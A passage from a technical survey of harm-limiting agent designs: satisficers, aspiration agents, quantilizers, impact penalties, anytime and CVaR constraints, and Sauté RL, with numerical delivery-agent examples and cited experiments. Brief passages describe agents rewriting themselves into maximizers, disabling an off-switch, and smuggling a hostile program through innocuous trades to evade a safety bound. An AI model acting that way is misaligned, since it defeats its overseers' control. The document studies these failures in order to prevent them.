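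In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself may turn itself into a maximizer, since this is often an easy way to reach its threshold. In a commenter's example, Sally needs an expected nine paperclips. A coin toss will give her either eight paperclips or an offer of nine, which she can refuse in order to get ten. A satisficer would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. If she first turns herself into a maximizer, she will refuse the nine and take ten, which raises her expectation to nine. An agent that could commit to a whole plan in advance would not need to rewrite itself, but it would still behave like a maximizer here. Requiring the agent to stay above its threshold forever doesn't help either. According to Armstrong, it could reach the threshold and then blind itself so that no bad news could lower its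 expectations.

SatisfIA, a research project on agents that don't maximize a utility function, replaces the threshold with a target, or aspiration. The agent must make its expected total equal the target, so it can't overshoot as a satisficer can. Before it starts, it works backward from the end of the task to find the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve from each state. It can meet any target between the two. At each step it picks one action that should bring it to the target or below and another that should bring it to the target or above. It then chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the expected total equal the target. After seeing what happens, it adjusts the target to the range it can still achieve.

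The project illustrates this with an agent that fetches apples from a market. If the agent walks, it always arrives, but public transport gets it there before closing only two times in three. At the market it can buy three apples or six. If the target is three, an agent that walks buys three every time. An agent that takes public transport has to buy an average of 4.5 when it arrives in time, to make up for the days when it doesn't. It buys three or six with equal probability, so it comes home with none, three or six, each a third of the time. Both agents meet the target exactly, because the guarantee covers only the average number of apples.

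SatisfIA warns that an agent asked to restore the Earth's preindustrial temperature could meet that target on average by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The project's algorithm can avoid such extremes because many policies usually meet a target, whereas only one or a few maximize a score. The agent can choose among the policies that meet the target by other criteria, such as low impact or low variability, the latter of which favors walking in the apple example.

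Harm should be one of those separate criteria. If the delivery agent had to complete all ten jobs and make reward minus penalties equal 500, doing every job carefully would overshoot the target by 100, and the agent would have to cause harm to lower its score. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to several targets at once, so a designer could set one target for reward and another of zero for harm. Its algorithm approximates the achievable combinations with simplices (triangles and their counterparts in other dimensions) and keeps the targets inside them at every step.

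### Quantilizers and harm that nobody has measured

All of these designs need a measure of harm to rule out harmful plans that score well. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed an agent called a quantilizer that can limit harm without measuring it. It starts from a base distribution of actions that people consider fairly safe, such as the choices a human would make. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, weighted by their probabilities in the base distribution. With q = 0.01, it picks from the best 1%.

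A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the base distribution. Its expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, whatever the true cost of each action, as long as no cost is negative. If the base distribution models human decisions and a human would cause a certain disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would cause it at most once in ten thousand. A maximizer would cause it every time if the action that caused it scored highest.

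The quantilizer is also the best agent that meets this bound. Since the cost could be concentrated on any single action, the bound holds for all possible costs only if no action is more than 1/q times as likely as before. To get the most utility within that limit, an agent should give the best action as much probability as allowed, then the next best, until no probability is left, which means picking from the top fraction q.

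The bound's usefulness depends on the base distribution. Ordinary human actions may cause large harms along with benefits large enough to offset them, and a quantilizer could keep most of the harms but lose the benefits.

Repeated decisions also weaken the bound. With q = 12.5%, the expected cost of each decision can be up to 8 times that of the base distribution. If the agent makes two such decisions separately, a pair of actions can be 64 times as likely as under the base distribution, whereas choosing the pair in a single decision keeps the factor at 8. If costs add up across decisions, deciding separately is safe enough, because the expected total is still at most 8 times as high. But some harms come from a combination of actions. For example, a trading agent might buy or sell one share each minute while another computer records its choices as ones and zeros, then runs the result as a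 program. A million trades could encode a hostile AI, even though no single trade is dangerous.

Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilizers to Markov decision processes by assuming that the unknown cost adds up over the states the agent visits. The base distribution becomes a reference policy, and the agent maximizes

expected reward − η × (largest ratio, over all states, of the agent's time there to the reference policy's time there)

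The weight η sets how cautious the agent is. If the reference policy spends 1% of its time in a hazardous area and the agent spends 5%, the ratio is 5. The agent never enters a state that the reference policy never enters, because the ratio would be infinite. Kosoy proved that such an agent needs to know only its current state and the time, or the state alone if rewards are discounted by a constant factor per step. An algorithm can find a suitable policy in polynomial time, so the method is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. But the method assumes that costs add up, so it doesn't cover harms like the trading agent's hidden program.

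The formula also has a flat region, because the penalty depends only on the largest ratio. An agent that already spends five times the usual amount of time in one state can spend up to five times the usual amount in any other at no further penalty. Only the largest ratio matters because the formula is designed for the worst case, in which the reference policy's total expected cost, limited to a fixed amount, falls entirely in the state with the highest ratio.

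### Two ways to limit impact

Alexander Turner's attainable utility preservation measures impact by how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals, not only the one it was given. For each goal, the agent compares how well it could do after the action with how well it could do after waiting. It counts gains as well as losses, because an agent that gains power can do more damage, and averages the differences. To scale the result, it divides this average by the total impact the designer allows, which is a chosen multiple of the impact of a small reference action, such as making one paperclip.

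In one of Turner's examples, an agent gets a utility of 1 for painting a square. It considers four goals: painting the square, leaving it unpainted, being in a closet and being outside the closet. Painting makes one goal impossible, so the impact is 1/4. With a reference impact of 0.5 and an allowance of one, the penalty is 0.5, so the agent still gains 0.5 by painting. It doesn't enter the closet, which has a one-way door, because that would make two goals impossible and gain it nothing.

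With any impact measure, the designer can set a hard limit or a price. Let u be a plan's utility, I its impact and R the impact allowance (not reward, as in earlier formulas):

- Constrained rule: choose the plan with the highest u among those with I ≤ R.
- Scaled rule: choose the plan with the highest u − I/R.

Under both rules, a larger R lets the agent accept plans with more impact, so Turner suggests starting with a tiny R and raising it until the agent does something useful. This fails if a catastrophic plan becomes the best one before then. Suppose a reasonable plan has a utility of 0.6 and an impact of 1, and a catastrophic plan has a utility of 1 and an impact of 10. Under the constrained rule, the agent adopts the reasonable plan when R reaches 1 and the catastrophic one when R reaches 10. Under the scaled rule, the reasonable plan beats doing nothing once R exceeds 1/0.6, or about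 1.7, and the catastrophic plan beats the reasonable one only when R exceeds (10 − 1)/(1 − 0.6) = 22.5.

The scaled rule tends to admit catastrophes later because the agent compares the extra utility with the extra impact. Turner proved that if a plan is ever best under the scaled rule, and no catastrophe comes before it under the constrained rule, then none comes before it under the scaled rule. But an agent using the scaled rule can skip a modest plan. If the reasonable plan had a utility of only 0.1 and the catastrophe an impact of 5, the agent would go straight from doing nothing to the catastrophe at R = 5. Under the constrained rule, it would choose the reasonable plan for every R from 1 up to 5.

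Turner's buffer criterion gives conditions that rule this out. It calls a setup α-buffered if R has to grow by a factor of at least 1 + α between the point where the agent is sure to have adopted a satisfactory plan and the earliest point where it could adopt a catastrophic one. With utility between 0 and 1, a simple sufficient condition is

(smallest catastrophic impact ÷ largest satisfactory impact) × (range of satisfactory utilities) ≥ 1 + α

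If every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any satisfactory plan, and satisfactory utilities span 0.3, the left side is 3, so R can triple safely. A more precise calculation also uses the lowest satisfactory utility. If that is 0.4 and the largest satisfactory impact is 1, a plan with a utility of 0.7 beats anything below 0.4 by the time R reaches 1/0.3, or about 3.3. A catastrophe can't beat even the worst satisfactory plan until R reaches (10 − 1)/(1 − 0.4) = 15. R can therefore safely increase by a factor of 4.5, which means α = 3.5.

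To use this result, the designer needs a trustworthy lower bound on the impact of catastrophes, but doesn't have to know every possible plan. The designer also needs a starting value for R, which the criterion doesn't provide. Depending on the units, R = 1 could already be too high, so Turner suggests starting from the impact of making one paperclip and increasing R by that amount each time.

One reader objected that a penalty on impact, unlike a hard limit, would not stop an AI from choosing a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would probably involve taking over the universe. Turner replied that utility can't exceed 1, so any plan whose impact is greater than R scores worse than doing nothing. For the same reason, the delivery agent stays careful when its reward is capped but its penalties are not. The cap can also keep an agent from resisting shutdown. In another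 of Turner's examples, an agent expects a 95% chance that a person will switch it off. Disabling the switch would preserve its ability to pursue every goal, which gives a scaled penalty of 1.9. Since it can't gain more than 1, it leaves the switch alone.

### Whether past impact should count

An agent that considers only the impact of its future actions can do a lot of damage in small steps. Suppose it expects that pressing a button will gain it 0.5 utility and incur a penalty of 0.1, but the button keeps failing. Each new press looks as good as the first, so the agent may keep pressing indefinitely. Turner's solution subtracts all past penalties from the value of any plan that involves acting, but not from the value of doing nothing. Because utility can't exceed 1, the agent stops after at most ten failed presses.

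This total counts both increases and decreases in what the agent can achieve, so the agent can't lower it by undoing what it has done. Once the agent has used up its allowance, it does nothing for the rest of a set period, which might be a hundred years. A capped penalty, by contrast, no longer discourages further impact once the cap is reached. But an agent that has used up its allowance also stops doing useful work, including repairs.

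Researchers also disagree about which baseline an agent should use to measure its impact. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, damage it has done counts until it is repaired, so the agent has a reason to clean up. The agent also has a reason to undo its own good work. In one test, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so once the agent has its reward, it can reduce its measured impact by putting the vase back on the belt. Such an agent might also interfere with other people, because it tries to preserve the opportunities predicted by a forecast that becomes more outdated over time.

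Attainable utility preservation avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on. A critic objected that if a faulty part makes the agent do something destructive, or an earthquake disrupts the work of its supervising engineers, the agent accepts the damaged world as its new starting point and has no reason to repair it. Turner answered that an agent whose model of the world has just proved wrong shouldn't be trusted to try again. It should stop and let people repair the damage, whereas an agent that tries to offset its impact might keep doing and undoing things on any scale.

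The critic accepted this for errors in the agent's model, but pointed out that earthquakes and bad luck can cause damage even when the model is right. The critic added that people may take a long time to notice the damage. Doing nothing is a safe response only if somebody else can see the damage and repair it.

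## Designs that keep harm costly past the limit

A rule that keeps an agent careful in an ordinary run may work badly after an accident, so the table compares five rules with and without one. It shows the best plan under each rule for the delivery agent from the earlier examples, which has ten jobs. Each job earns a reward of 60 if done carefully (no harm), 100 if done fast (1 unit of harm) or 105 if done recklessly (20 units). The accident is outside the agent's control and causes 3 units of harm before the first job. Rewards are shown before any penalty, and the harm figures exclude the accident.

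| Rule | Ordinary run | Reward | Harm | After the accident | Reward | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 50 per unit, capped at 150 | Ten reckless | 1,050 | 200 | Ten reckless | 1,050 | 200 |
| Price of 50 per unit, no cap | Ten careful | 600 | 0 | Ten careful | 600 | 0 |
| Run ends when harm reaches 3, no other penalty | Two fast, seven careful, then one reckless | 725 | 22 | No jobs | 0 | 0 |
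| Total harm must never exceed 3 | Three fast, seven careful | 720 | 3 | Ten careful | 600 | 0 |
| Harm on each job must not exceed 1 | Ten fast | 1,000 | 10 | Ten fast | 1,000 | 10 |

Only the uncapped penalty keeps the agent from causing any harm in both cases. With this penalty, the accident lowers every plan's score by the same 150, so it doesn't change which plan is best. But a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. If the reckless route earned more than 1,060 for some job, the agent would take it despite the penalty of 1,000. Raising the penalty makes this less likely but can also make the agent too cautious.

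When the run ends at 3 units, the agent does its reckless job last. McMahan and Zhu (2024) criticize rules of this kind in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* because the agent keeps the reward it earned before breaking the budget, which gives it an incentive to choose unsafe actions. After the accident, the agent makes no deliveries, although it could have made ten without causing harm.

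The limit on total harm works well in both cases. The accident uses up the whole budget, and the agent then drives carefully. However, if the accident causes more than 3 units of harm, every plan breaks the limit.

The accident doesn't change the per-job limit, because accumulated harm doesn't count toward it. A hundred jobs would bring 100 units of harm. The limit's effect also depends on what counts as a job. If the operator's software split a reckless delivery into twenty legs and counted each as a job with 1 unit of harm, the limit would allow all of them.

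### Limits that hold at every moment

McMahan and Zhu study the limit on total harm in its strictest form, which they call an anytime constraint. At no step of any possible run may the cost so far exceed the budget B:

Pr(c₁ + … + c_k ≤ B for every step k) = 1

If costs are never negative, an anytime constraint is the same as a per-run constraint, because the total is largest at the end. The two differ when an agent can regain some of its budget. In McMahan and Zhu's example, a car's cost is the fuel it burns, its budget is the size of its tank, and refueling counts as a negative cost. A limit on only the final total would allow a route that needs two tankfuls before the first gas station. The anytime constraint rules out that route, because the car would run out of fuel before reaching the station.

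Here too, an agent has to remember the harm it has already caused to do well. Suppose the delivery agent has two jobs and a budget of 1, and the fast route now causes 1 unit of harm half the time and none otherwise. An agent with no memory can use the fast route for only one job, because using it for both might cause 2 units. It earns 160. An agent with memory can use the fast route for the first job and, if that caused no harm, use it again for the second, which earns 180 on average. McMahan and Zhu prove that the loss from having no memory can be arbitrarily large, even in a problem with one state, two actions and two steps.

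The agent only needs to remember the running total, so McMahan and Zhu's algorithm adds this total to the state. Working forward from the start of the run, the algorithm keeps only the totals that the agent can reach through actions that, when taken, could not exceed the budget whatever their outcome. Any standard planning or learning method can solve the resulting problem. As with Ho and colleagues' recursive constraint, the best policy never has to choose at random.

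Finding that policy exactly is NP-hard. The proof uses the knapsack problem, in which a hiker picks items of different weights and values to carry the most value within a weight limit. An agent faces the same problem when it has to choose which jobs to do fast and each job has its own harm and its own extra reward for speed.

The difficulty comes from the number of harm totals the agent might reach. With whole units of harm and a budget of 3, only four totals are possible, so ten jobs give at most 40 situations to plan for. If the harm varies from job to job by irregular fractions, 15 jobs can produce 2¹⁵, or 32,768, totals. McMahan and Zhu's exact method took about a minute on a test problem with 15 steps. With two budgets, such as one for harm and one for fuel, even finding a policy that meets both is NP-hard.

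They therefore also propose an approximation that rounds each cost down to a multiple of some small unit, which leaves far fewer totals. Solving problems with 100 steps this way took about two seconds. The resulting policy achieves at least as much reward as the exact solution but may slightly exceed the budget, which is acceptable for many resources but less so for harm. A designer who wants strict compliance can subtract the possible overrun from the budget, but, as with a budget that ends the run, even a slightly smaller budget can greatly reduce the reward. For the delivery agent, lowering the limit from 3 to 2.9 rules out one of the three fast jobs and reduces the reward from 720 to 680.

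### Per-step limits and violations that cannot cancel

An agent that doesn't know in advance what each action costs will break a per-step constraint while it learns. Researchers measure how badly by adding up how far the cost c of each action exceeds the threshold τ:

violation = sum of max(c − τ, 0) over all steps of all runs

A designer can penalize the total amount by which costs exceed a threshold. As in Peng and colleagues' method for language models, costs below the threshold then don't offset costs above it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2023) gives an example with a threshold of zero in which the cost alternates between −1 and +1 over 100 runs. The costs add up to zero, but the excesses add up to 50. The agent therefore receives the full penalty for each further unit above the threshold, whatever it did before.

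Several results from 2026 bound how fast such violations can grow during learning. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, prove that with their algorithm, total violation grows at most roughly with the square root of the number of runs. A hundred times as many runs allow about ten times as much violation, so the average allowed per run falls by a factor of ten. If every action that exceeds the threshold exceeds it by at least some minimum amount, the total grows far more slowly.

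*Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) gives a square-root bound on violations in which a run under budget cannot offset a run over it. Its algorithm uses a penalty weight that accumulates only the estimated excesses. But it compares each policy's expected cost over a whole run with the budget, so safe steps can still offset unsafe ones within a run. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves a bound on violations, also without offsetting, for an agent that chooses among controllers. This bound does not get worse when even the safest choices leave little room below the limit, although the bound on lost reward does.

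An action within the limit can also lead to a dangerous state later. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, give the example of a self-driving car that has to slow down or turn before it reaches a hazard. They call a state potentially unsafe if every action there has some chance of leading to an unsafe state, and they find all these states by working backward from the end of the run.

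Zuo and colleagues tested how much this backward reasoning matters. In a five-step problem, the higher-reward branch of two led to a state where both available actions broke the limit. Over 10,000 runs, their algorithm never entered that branch again after learning that both actions were unsafe, and its total violation was about 12. A version that judged each action only by its own cost entered the branch about 9,910 more times and had a total violation of 1,994.

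Rare dangers take longer to find. In another test, one action earned more reward than the alternative but sometimes led to a state with no safe action. When this happened 40% of the time, the agent took the risky action about 117 times before ruling it out. When it happened 5% of the time, the agent took it about 932 times. The total violation was the same in both cases, because the agent needed the same number of visits to the dangerous state to recognize it.

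Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) test limits such as the force on a walking robot's joints. Their method, from *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, multiplies the agent's current and later reward by e^(−λc) whenever it causes cost c. An accident then shrinks the future reward of every plan by the same factor, so, as with an uncapped penalty, it doesn't change which plan is best. But like a capped penalty, the method penalizes all large harms almost equally. With λ at 0.5, 20 units of harm remove 99.995% of the reward, so 20,000 units can remove at most another 0.005%. Milosevic and colleagues prove that their measure of survival can stay fixed while total cost grows without bound.

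*Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) uses a related method in which a violation causes the agent to lose all later reward, with a probability proportional to the violation's severity. For less critical constraints, this probability stays below one so the agent can learn to recover from a mistake. If the agent breaks several constraints at once, only the largest of their probabilities counts. This keeps the penalty from becoming overwhelming, but the lesser violations at that step add nothing to it.

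### The average of the worst runs

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction α of runs, such as the worst 5%, so unlike a chance constraint, it depends on how large those losses are. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) introduced a way to optimize CVaR for investors who want to reduce the risk of high losses.

Under a chance constraint that lets it exceed 3 units of harm in 5% of runs, a delivery agent causes 200 units in each of those runs, so the average of its worst 5% is 200. If the designer instead requires this average, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), to be at most 3, the agent's best plan is three fast jobs and seven careful ones in every run, as it is under the strict limit. *Tightening CVaR Approximations via Scenario-Wise Scaling for Chance-Constrained Programming* (2026) describes the difference between the two constraints in terms of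 scaling. Making every violation ten times as large doesn't affect whether a plan meets a chance constraint, but it changes the plan's CVaR.

CVaR penalizes each additional unit of harm in almost the reverse pattern of a capped penalty. Suppose the designer subtracts λ times the CVaR from the agent's expected reward. The best plan is also best for an agent that receives no penalty for harm up to some level v and a penalty of λ/α for each unit above it. Here v is roughly the level of harm that the plan exceeds in a fraction α of runs. If λ is 10 and α is 5%, each unit above v adds 200 to the penalty, however much harm the agent has already caused.

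CVaR also copes better with rare accidents than a strict limit does. If something outside the agent's control causes 4 units of harm in 1% of runs, no policy can keep every run within a limit of 3. But an agent that always drives carefully averages 0.8 units in its worst 5% of runs, which is well within the limit. However, CVaR is an average judged from the start of the run, so less harmful runs among the worst 5% can offset more harmful ones. If the agent causes no harm in the other 99% of runs, it could add another 11 units after each accident and still meet the limit, since 1% × 15 ÷ 5% = 3.

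Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested standard training methods by this measure in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*. They trained simulated robots to navigate among hazards, using five common algorithms that target average cost. The worst tenth of runs cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget of 25. On one task, an algorithm's average cost was 19, within the budget, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 139.

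Making the constraints stricter didn't solve this. Tetteh and Fleming tried four approaches on a navigation task, including a budget-tracking state and penalties based directly on CVaR. As the penalties increased, the robot's reward fell toward zero, while the cost in the worst tenth of cases stayed above about 130.

Tetteh and Fleming had much more success with simulated running and walking robots that had a speed limit than with navigation tasks. On three of the four speed-limit tasks, their method kept the worst-tenth cost within the budget in every training run, and so did simpler variants on the two tasks where they tried them. They suggest that a limit on the worst runs is achievable when a robot can often be safe and successful in the same run. Robots were both in at least 99.5% of runs on two of the speed-limit tasks, compared with 7% on one of the navigation tasks. However, on each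 speed-limit task at least one method kept the worst runs within budget, while none did on any navigation task, so something else about navigation could be the cause.

### When every option breaks the rule

If an accident causes 4 units of harm and the limit is 3, all the agent's remaining plans break the limit, and the rule doesn't rank them. Even if such an accident is only possible, no policy can meet a strict limit with certainty. McMahan and Zhu's algorithm returns "Infeasible" in that case, so an agent that has to act anyway needs a fallback rule.

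Some algorithms ignore safety costs when the agent believes that it has no safe action. Xiong and colleagues' agent and Zuo and colleagues' agent then pick the action with the highest expected reward. This is compatible with their proofs, which assume that a safe policy exists from the starting state, so an agent that has learned enough will avoid such situations. But if an event that the model left out puts the agent in one, it will disregard any further harm. With this fallback, the delivery agent would respond to a 4-unit accident by driving recklessly on all ten jobs and causing another 200 units of harm.

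A safer fallback is to minimize harm, measured as either the worst single violation or the total. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) minimizes the worst violation, and *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses a similar rule. Both methods maximize reward where the agent can stay safe and reduce harm where it can't.

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that an agent that minimizes only its worst violation can commit an unlimited number of smaller ones. Given a choice between one collision with 3 units of harm and nine collisions with 2 units each, it would choose the nine, for a total of 18 units. The agent also gets little to learn from, because avoiding a smaller collision doesn't change the worst violation.

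Ganai and colleagues therefore minimize the discounted total. They prove that, if the world has no randomness and future harm is discounted only slightly, this also returns the agent to a state from which it can stay safe, provided any policy can. An agent that minimizes only the worst violation might never return, even if it could. However, adding up harms makes many small ones equivalent to one large one. If a broken bone counts as 3 units and a dented bumper as 2, nine dents may well be better than one broken bone despite their higher total, and the designer should change the units before minimizing the total.

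### Combining a hard limit with a price

A hard limit and an uncapped price have different weaknesses, so using both can cover some of each one's gaps. Suppose the delivery agent's total harm must not exceed 3, each unit of harm also costs it 50, and only the price applies once the limit is impossible to meet. The next table adds an accident that causes 4 units of harm before the first job, and a rush job that pays 2,000 if done by the reckless route. It shows how much harm the agent causes in addition to the accident.

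| Situation | Price alone | Limit alone | Limit and price | Limit and price, with least further harm as the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ordinary jobs | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One rush job | 20 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Accident of 4 units | 0 | No plan allowed | 0 | 0 |
| Accident and rush job | 20 | No plan allowed | 20 | 0 |

The limit stops the agent from taking the rush job, which would earn 2,000 and incur a penalty of 1,000. The penalty discourages the 3 units of harm that the limit would allow, and it keeps the agent careful after an accident has made the limit impossible to meet. The combination fails only when the rush job and the accident occur in the same run, because the limit no longer applies and the reward exceeds the penalty. If the agent must instead choose the plan with the least further harm whenever the limit is impossible to meet, it drives carefully in that case too.

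Without that fallback, the penalty for harm has to be high enough by itself to keep the agent careful. At a penalty of 30, a fast job scores 70 and a careful one 60. After an accident of 3 units, the limit still applies, and the agent causes no further harm. After an accident of 4 units, only the penalty applies, so the agent drives fast on all ten jobs and causes ten more units of harm. In this example, any penalty above 40 would keep the agent careful.

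Wei and colleagues' agent picks the action with the highest expected reward minus a penalty, which is Z times the estimated excess over the limit. During training, Z grows with every violation, never falls, and is at least k in run k. The ordinary Lagrangian weight, by contrast, falls again whenever the agent stays under its limit. If the most reward a run can give is 20, then after 200 runs the penalty for an estimated excess of more than 0.1 is larger than any possible reward. The penalty still favors smaller violations when every action breaks the limit, although the proofs assume that a safe action is always available.

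Zhang and colleagues avoid weighing harm against reward at all. In *FAITH*, one neural network proposes actions that earn a high reward, and another, called a filter, corrects them before the robot moves. The filter learns to minimize

(distance from the proposed action)² + λ × max(predicted worst harm + safety margin, 0)

and λ increases during training. If there are safe actions, the filter approaches the one closest to the proposal. If there are none, the penalty applies to every action, and the filter approaches the one with the least predicted harm. A filter that minimizes this formula exactly comes within D²/λ of the least possible harm, where D is the largest distance between any two actions. With D at 2 and λ at 400, the difference is at most 0.01. A large reward can't outbid this penalty because the formula doesn't include reward.

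In simulation, a humanoid robot that had to walk while keeping clear of a protected area was safe 99.95% of the time and kept 97% of the reward it earned without the filter. In another task, someone pushes the robot while it stands near a person. It steadies itself after a light push, but after a strong one it gives up its balance and falls away from the person, although it got no reward for falling that way. Because the filter relies on a learned prediction of harm, Zhang and colleagues don't claim a formal guarantee. The filter also considers only the worst harm ahead, so a robot that can't avoid causing harm could still cause many smaller harms at no extra penalty.

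## Simulations of agents with safety budgets

The guarantees for strict limits mostly apply to agents that can work out the best plan or learn it in small, well-behaved problems. Simulated robots usually have to learn with a neural network. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) introduced a widely used way to give them a budget, which adds the remaining budget to what the robot observes and changes the robot's score once it has overspent.

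Sootla and colleagues trace the first half of this idea to work in control theory by Daryin and Kurzhanski in 2005. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) had already added a "safety budget" (the damage an agent can still sustain) to the state. *Sauté RL* made the idea easy to combine with existing learning algorithms, because it changes only the simulated environment, not the algorithm.

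### The Sauté rule

The remaining budget z starts at d and changes after each step:

z₀ = d,  zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − lₜ) ÷ γ

Here lₜ is the harm from step t and γ is a discount factor for harm. The formula is the same as the one for Ho and colleagues' allowance, except that it uses actual harm instead of expected harm. In the experiments, γ was 1, so each unit of harm used up one unit of budget.

The paper describes the task by a cost to minimize instead of a reward to maximize. The agent's cost for step t is

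the ordinary task cost if zₜ ≥ 0,  or a constant n if zₜ < 0

Ideally, n would be infinite. Sootla and colleagues prove that any optimal policy with a finite expected cost would then stay within the budget with probability one. Learning algorithms can't handle an infinite cost, so in practice n is a large number. The paper also proves that as n grows, the best achievable score approaches the best score for infinite n. But with any finite n, an agent may accept a small chance of overspending if it gains enough on the task.

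Harm costs are never negative, so an agent that has overspent can't bring z back to zero. Every later step then has a cost of n, whatever the agent does. Under a capped penalty, the delivery agent still earns rewards after reaching the cap, so it has a reason to be reckless. The Sauté rule takes away those rewards too, so an agent that has overspent has no reason to prefer careful deliveries to reckless ones, or to none at all. SAC, one of the algorithms in the experiments, adds a bonus for varied behavior, so its best policy after a breach is to act at random. With other algorithms, the agent's behavior after a breach depends on how its network happens to generalize.

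The formula has the same gap as Chen and colleagues' rule for budgets that end the run. It bases an action's cost on the budget left *before* the action, so the delivery agent would again leave a reckless job until last. The paper's theory avoids this because it assumes that runs never end. In a run of fixed length, the designer can close the gap by using the budget left after the action.

### Results on simulated robots

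Sootla and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. In the first, the agent swings up a pendulum, and in the second, it balances a double pendulum. The harm cost is highest when the pole leans 25 degrees to one side, but it is still 0.5 per step when the pole is exactly upright, so the agent has to use some of its budget to do the task well. In the third task, a robot arm reaches for a target near an unsafe region. In the fourth, from Safety Gym, a robot has to get around a large hazard to reach its goal.

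In the Sauté experiments, each method was trained with five random seeds, and each resulting policy was tested on 100 runs. On the pendulum swing-up task, three standard algorithms (PPO, TRPO and SAC) stayed within the budget of 30 in every test run when combined with the Sauté rule. The Lagrangian versions of these algorithms and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) each exceeded it in at least one run. Test runs can't establish that a policy will stay within the budget with probability one. A policy that exceeds the budget in 0.6% of runs would have about a 5% chance of staying within it for 500 runs.

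On the double pendulum, the methods that target average cost learned to favor the task from some starting positions and safety from others. They met the limit on average, but some runs resembled those of an unconstrained agent. As with the rover in the cave, safe runs offset harmful ones, although this simulation had no randomness after the start.

The next table shows harm per run during training for the robot arm, which had a budget of 10, and for Point, a simple Safety Gym robot with a budget of 20.

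| Method | Arm, mean | Arm, 99th percentile | Point, mean | Point, 90th percentile | Point, 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no constraint | 18.15 | 19.36 | 16.18 | 52 | 55.08 |
| CPO | 9.95 | 13.18 | 17.92 | 52 | 58.04 |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 6.44 | 14.85 | 19.21 | 52 | 55.05 |
| Limit on the worst 1% of runs | 7.81 | 17.41 | 0.93 | 0 | 33.02 |
| Sauté TRPO | 4.51 | 9.12 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

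CPO and Lagrangian TRPO kept the Point robot's average safety cost below 20, but at least a tenth of its runs had a safety cost of 52 or more. This comparison favors the Sauté rule because Sootla and colleagues set the budget at about the average cost of an unconstrained robot. Keeping the average within budget therefore required almost no change in behavior, and a tighter limit would probably have reduced the number of high-cost runs. The arm is a fairer test because its unconstrained average was well over the budget. On the arm too, only the Sauté rule kept the 99th percentile of cost within the budget.

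The Sauté rule was less reliable in Safety Gym than on the pendulum. When Sootla and colleagues tested the trained policies separately, a few runs still broke the budget. In a few others, the robot seemed to give up on the task to stay safe, which lowered the average task score.

### Removing parts of the method

Sootla and colleagues tested which part of the method matters by removing each part in turn on the double pendulum, with a budget of 40. Without the constant cost n, the agent behaved like one with no constraint, although it could still observe its budget. Without the budget in its observations, the agent could not tell how much it had left, so it stayed well below the limit, and it did much worse at the task.

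On the swing-up task, removing the budget from the observations did little damage. All the runs started from nearly the same position, so the remaining budget at any given time was about the same in every run, and the agent didn't need to observe it. An experimenter who tested only this task could easily conclude that budget tracking is unnecessary.

They also varied n on the double pendulum:

| n | Mean task score (higher is better) | Mean harm | 95th percentile of harm |
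|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.87 | 37.56 | 39.68 |
| 10 | 71.68 | 38.38 | 39.47 |
| 100 | 79.29 | 37.71 | 39.69 |
| 1,000 | 83.95 | 38.15 | 39.40 |
| 10,000 | 78.95 | 38.09 | 39.50 |
| 100,000 | 76.42 | 37.92 | 39.45 |

With n at 0, an agent that overspends loses only its later rewards, as if the run had ended. That was enough to keep at least 95% of runs within the budget. Raising n to 100 reduced the number of outliers, but values of 10,000 and above produced more of them, in both harm and task score. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, since ordinary task scores were between 0 and 1 per step. The percentiles stop at the 95th, so they don't show how much harm the outlier runs did after overspending.

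Since the budget is part of the state, an operator can change it without retraining the agent. Apart from some outliers, policies trained with a budget of 60 did about as well with budgets of 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 kept the agent within its limit more reliably.

### Raising the budget during training

The Sauté rule does not prevent violations while the agent is still learning. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) proposes a remedy called Simmer, which starts training with a strict budget and gradually raises it to the target. The researchers had noticed that agents with smaller budgets caused smaller bursts of harm early in training. They suggest that an agent quickly learns to avoid extremely unsafe actions under a strict budget and can then explore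 more safely under a looser one.

Simmer has two ways to adjust the budget. One follows a planned schedule but corrects it based on the latest gap between planned budget and observed cost, and on the sum of recent gaps. The other learns by trial and error whether to lower, keep or raise the budget. It receives a reward of 2 for lowering the budget when the agent is clearly over it, or for raising the budget when the agent is well below it.

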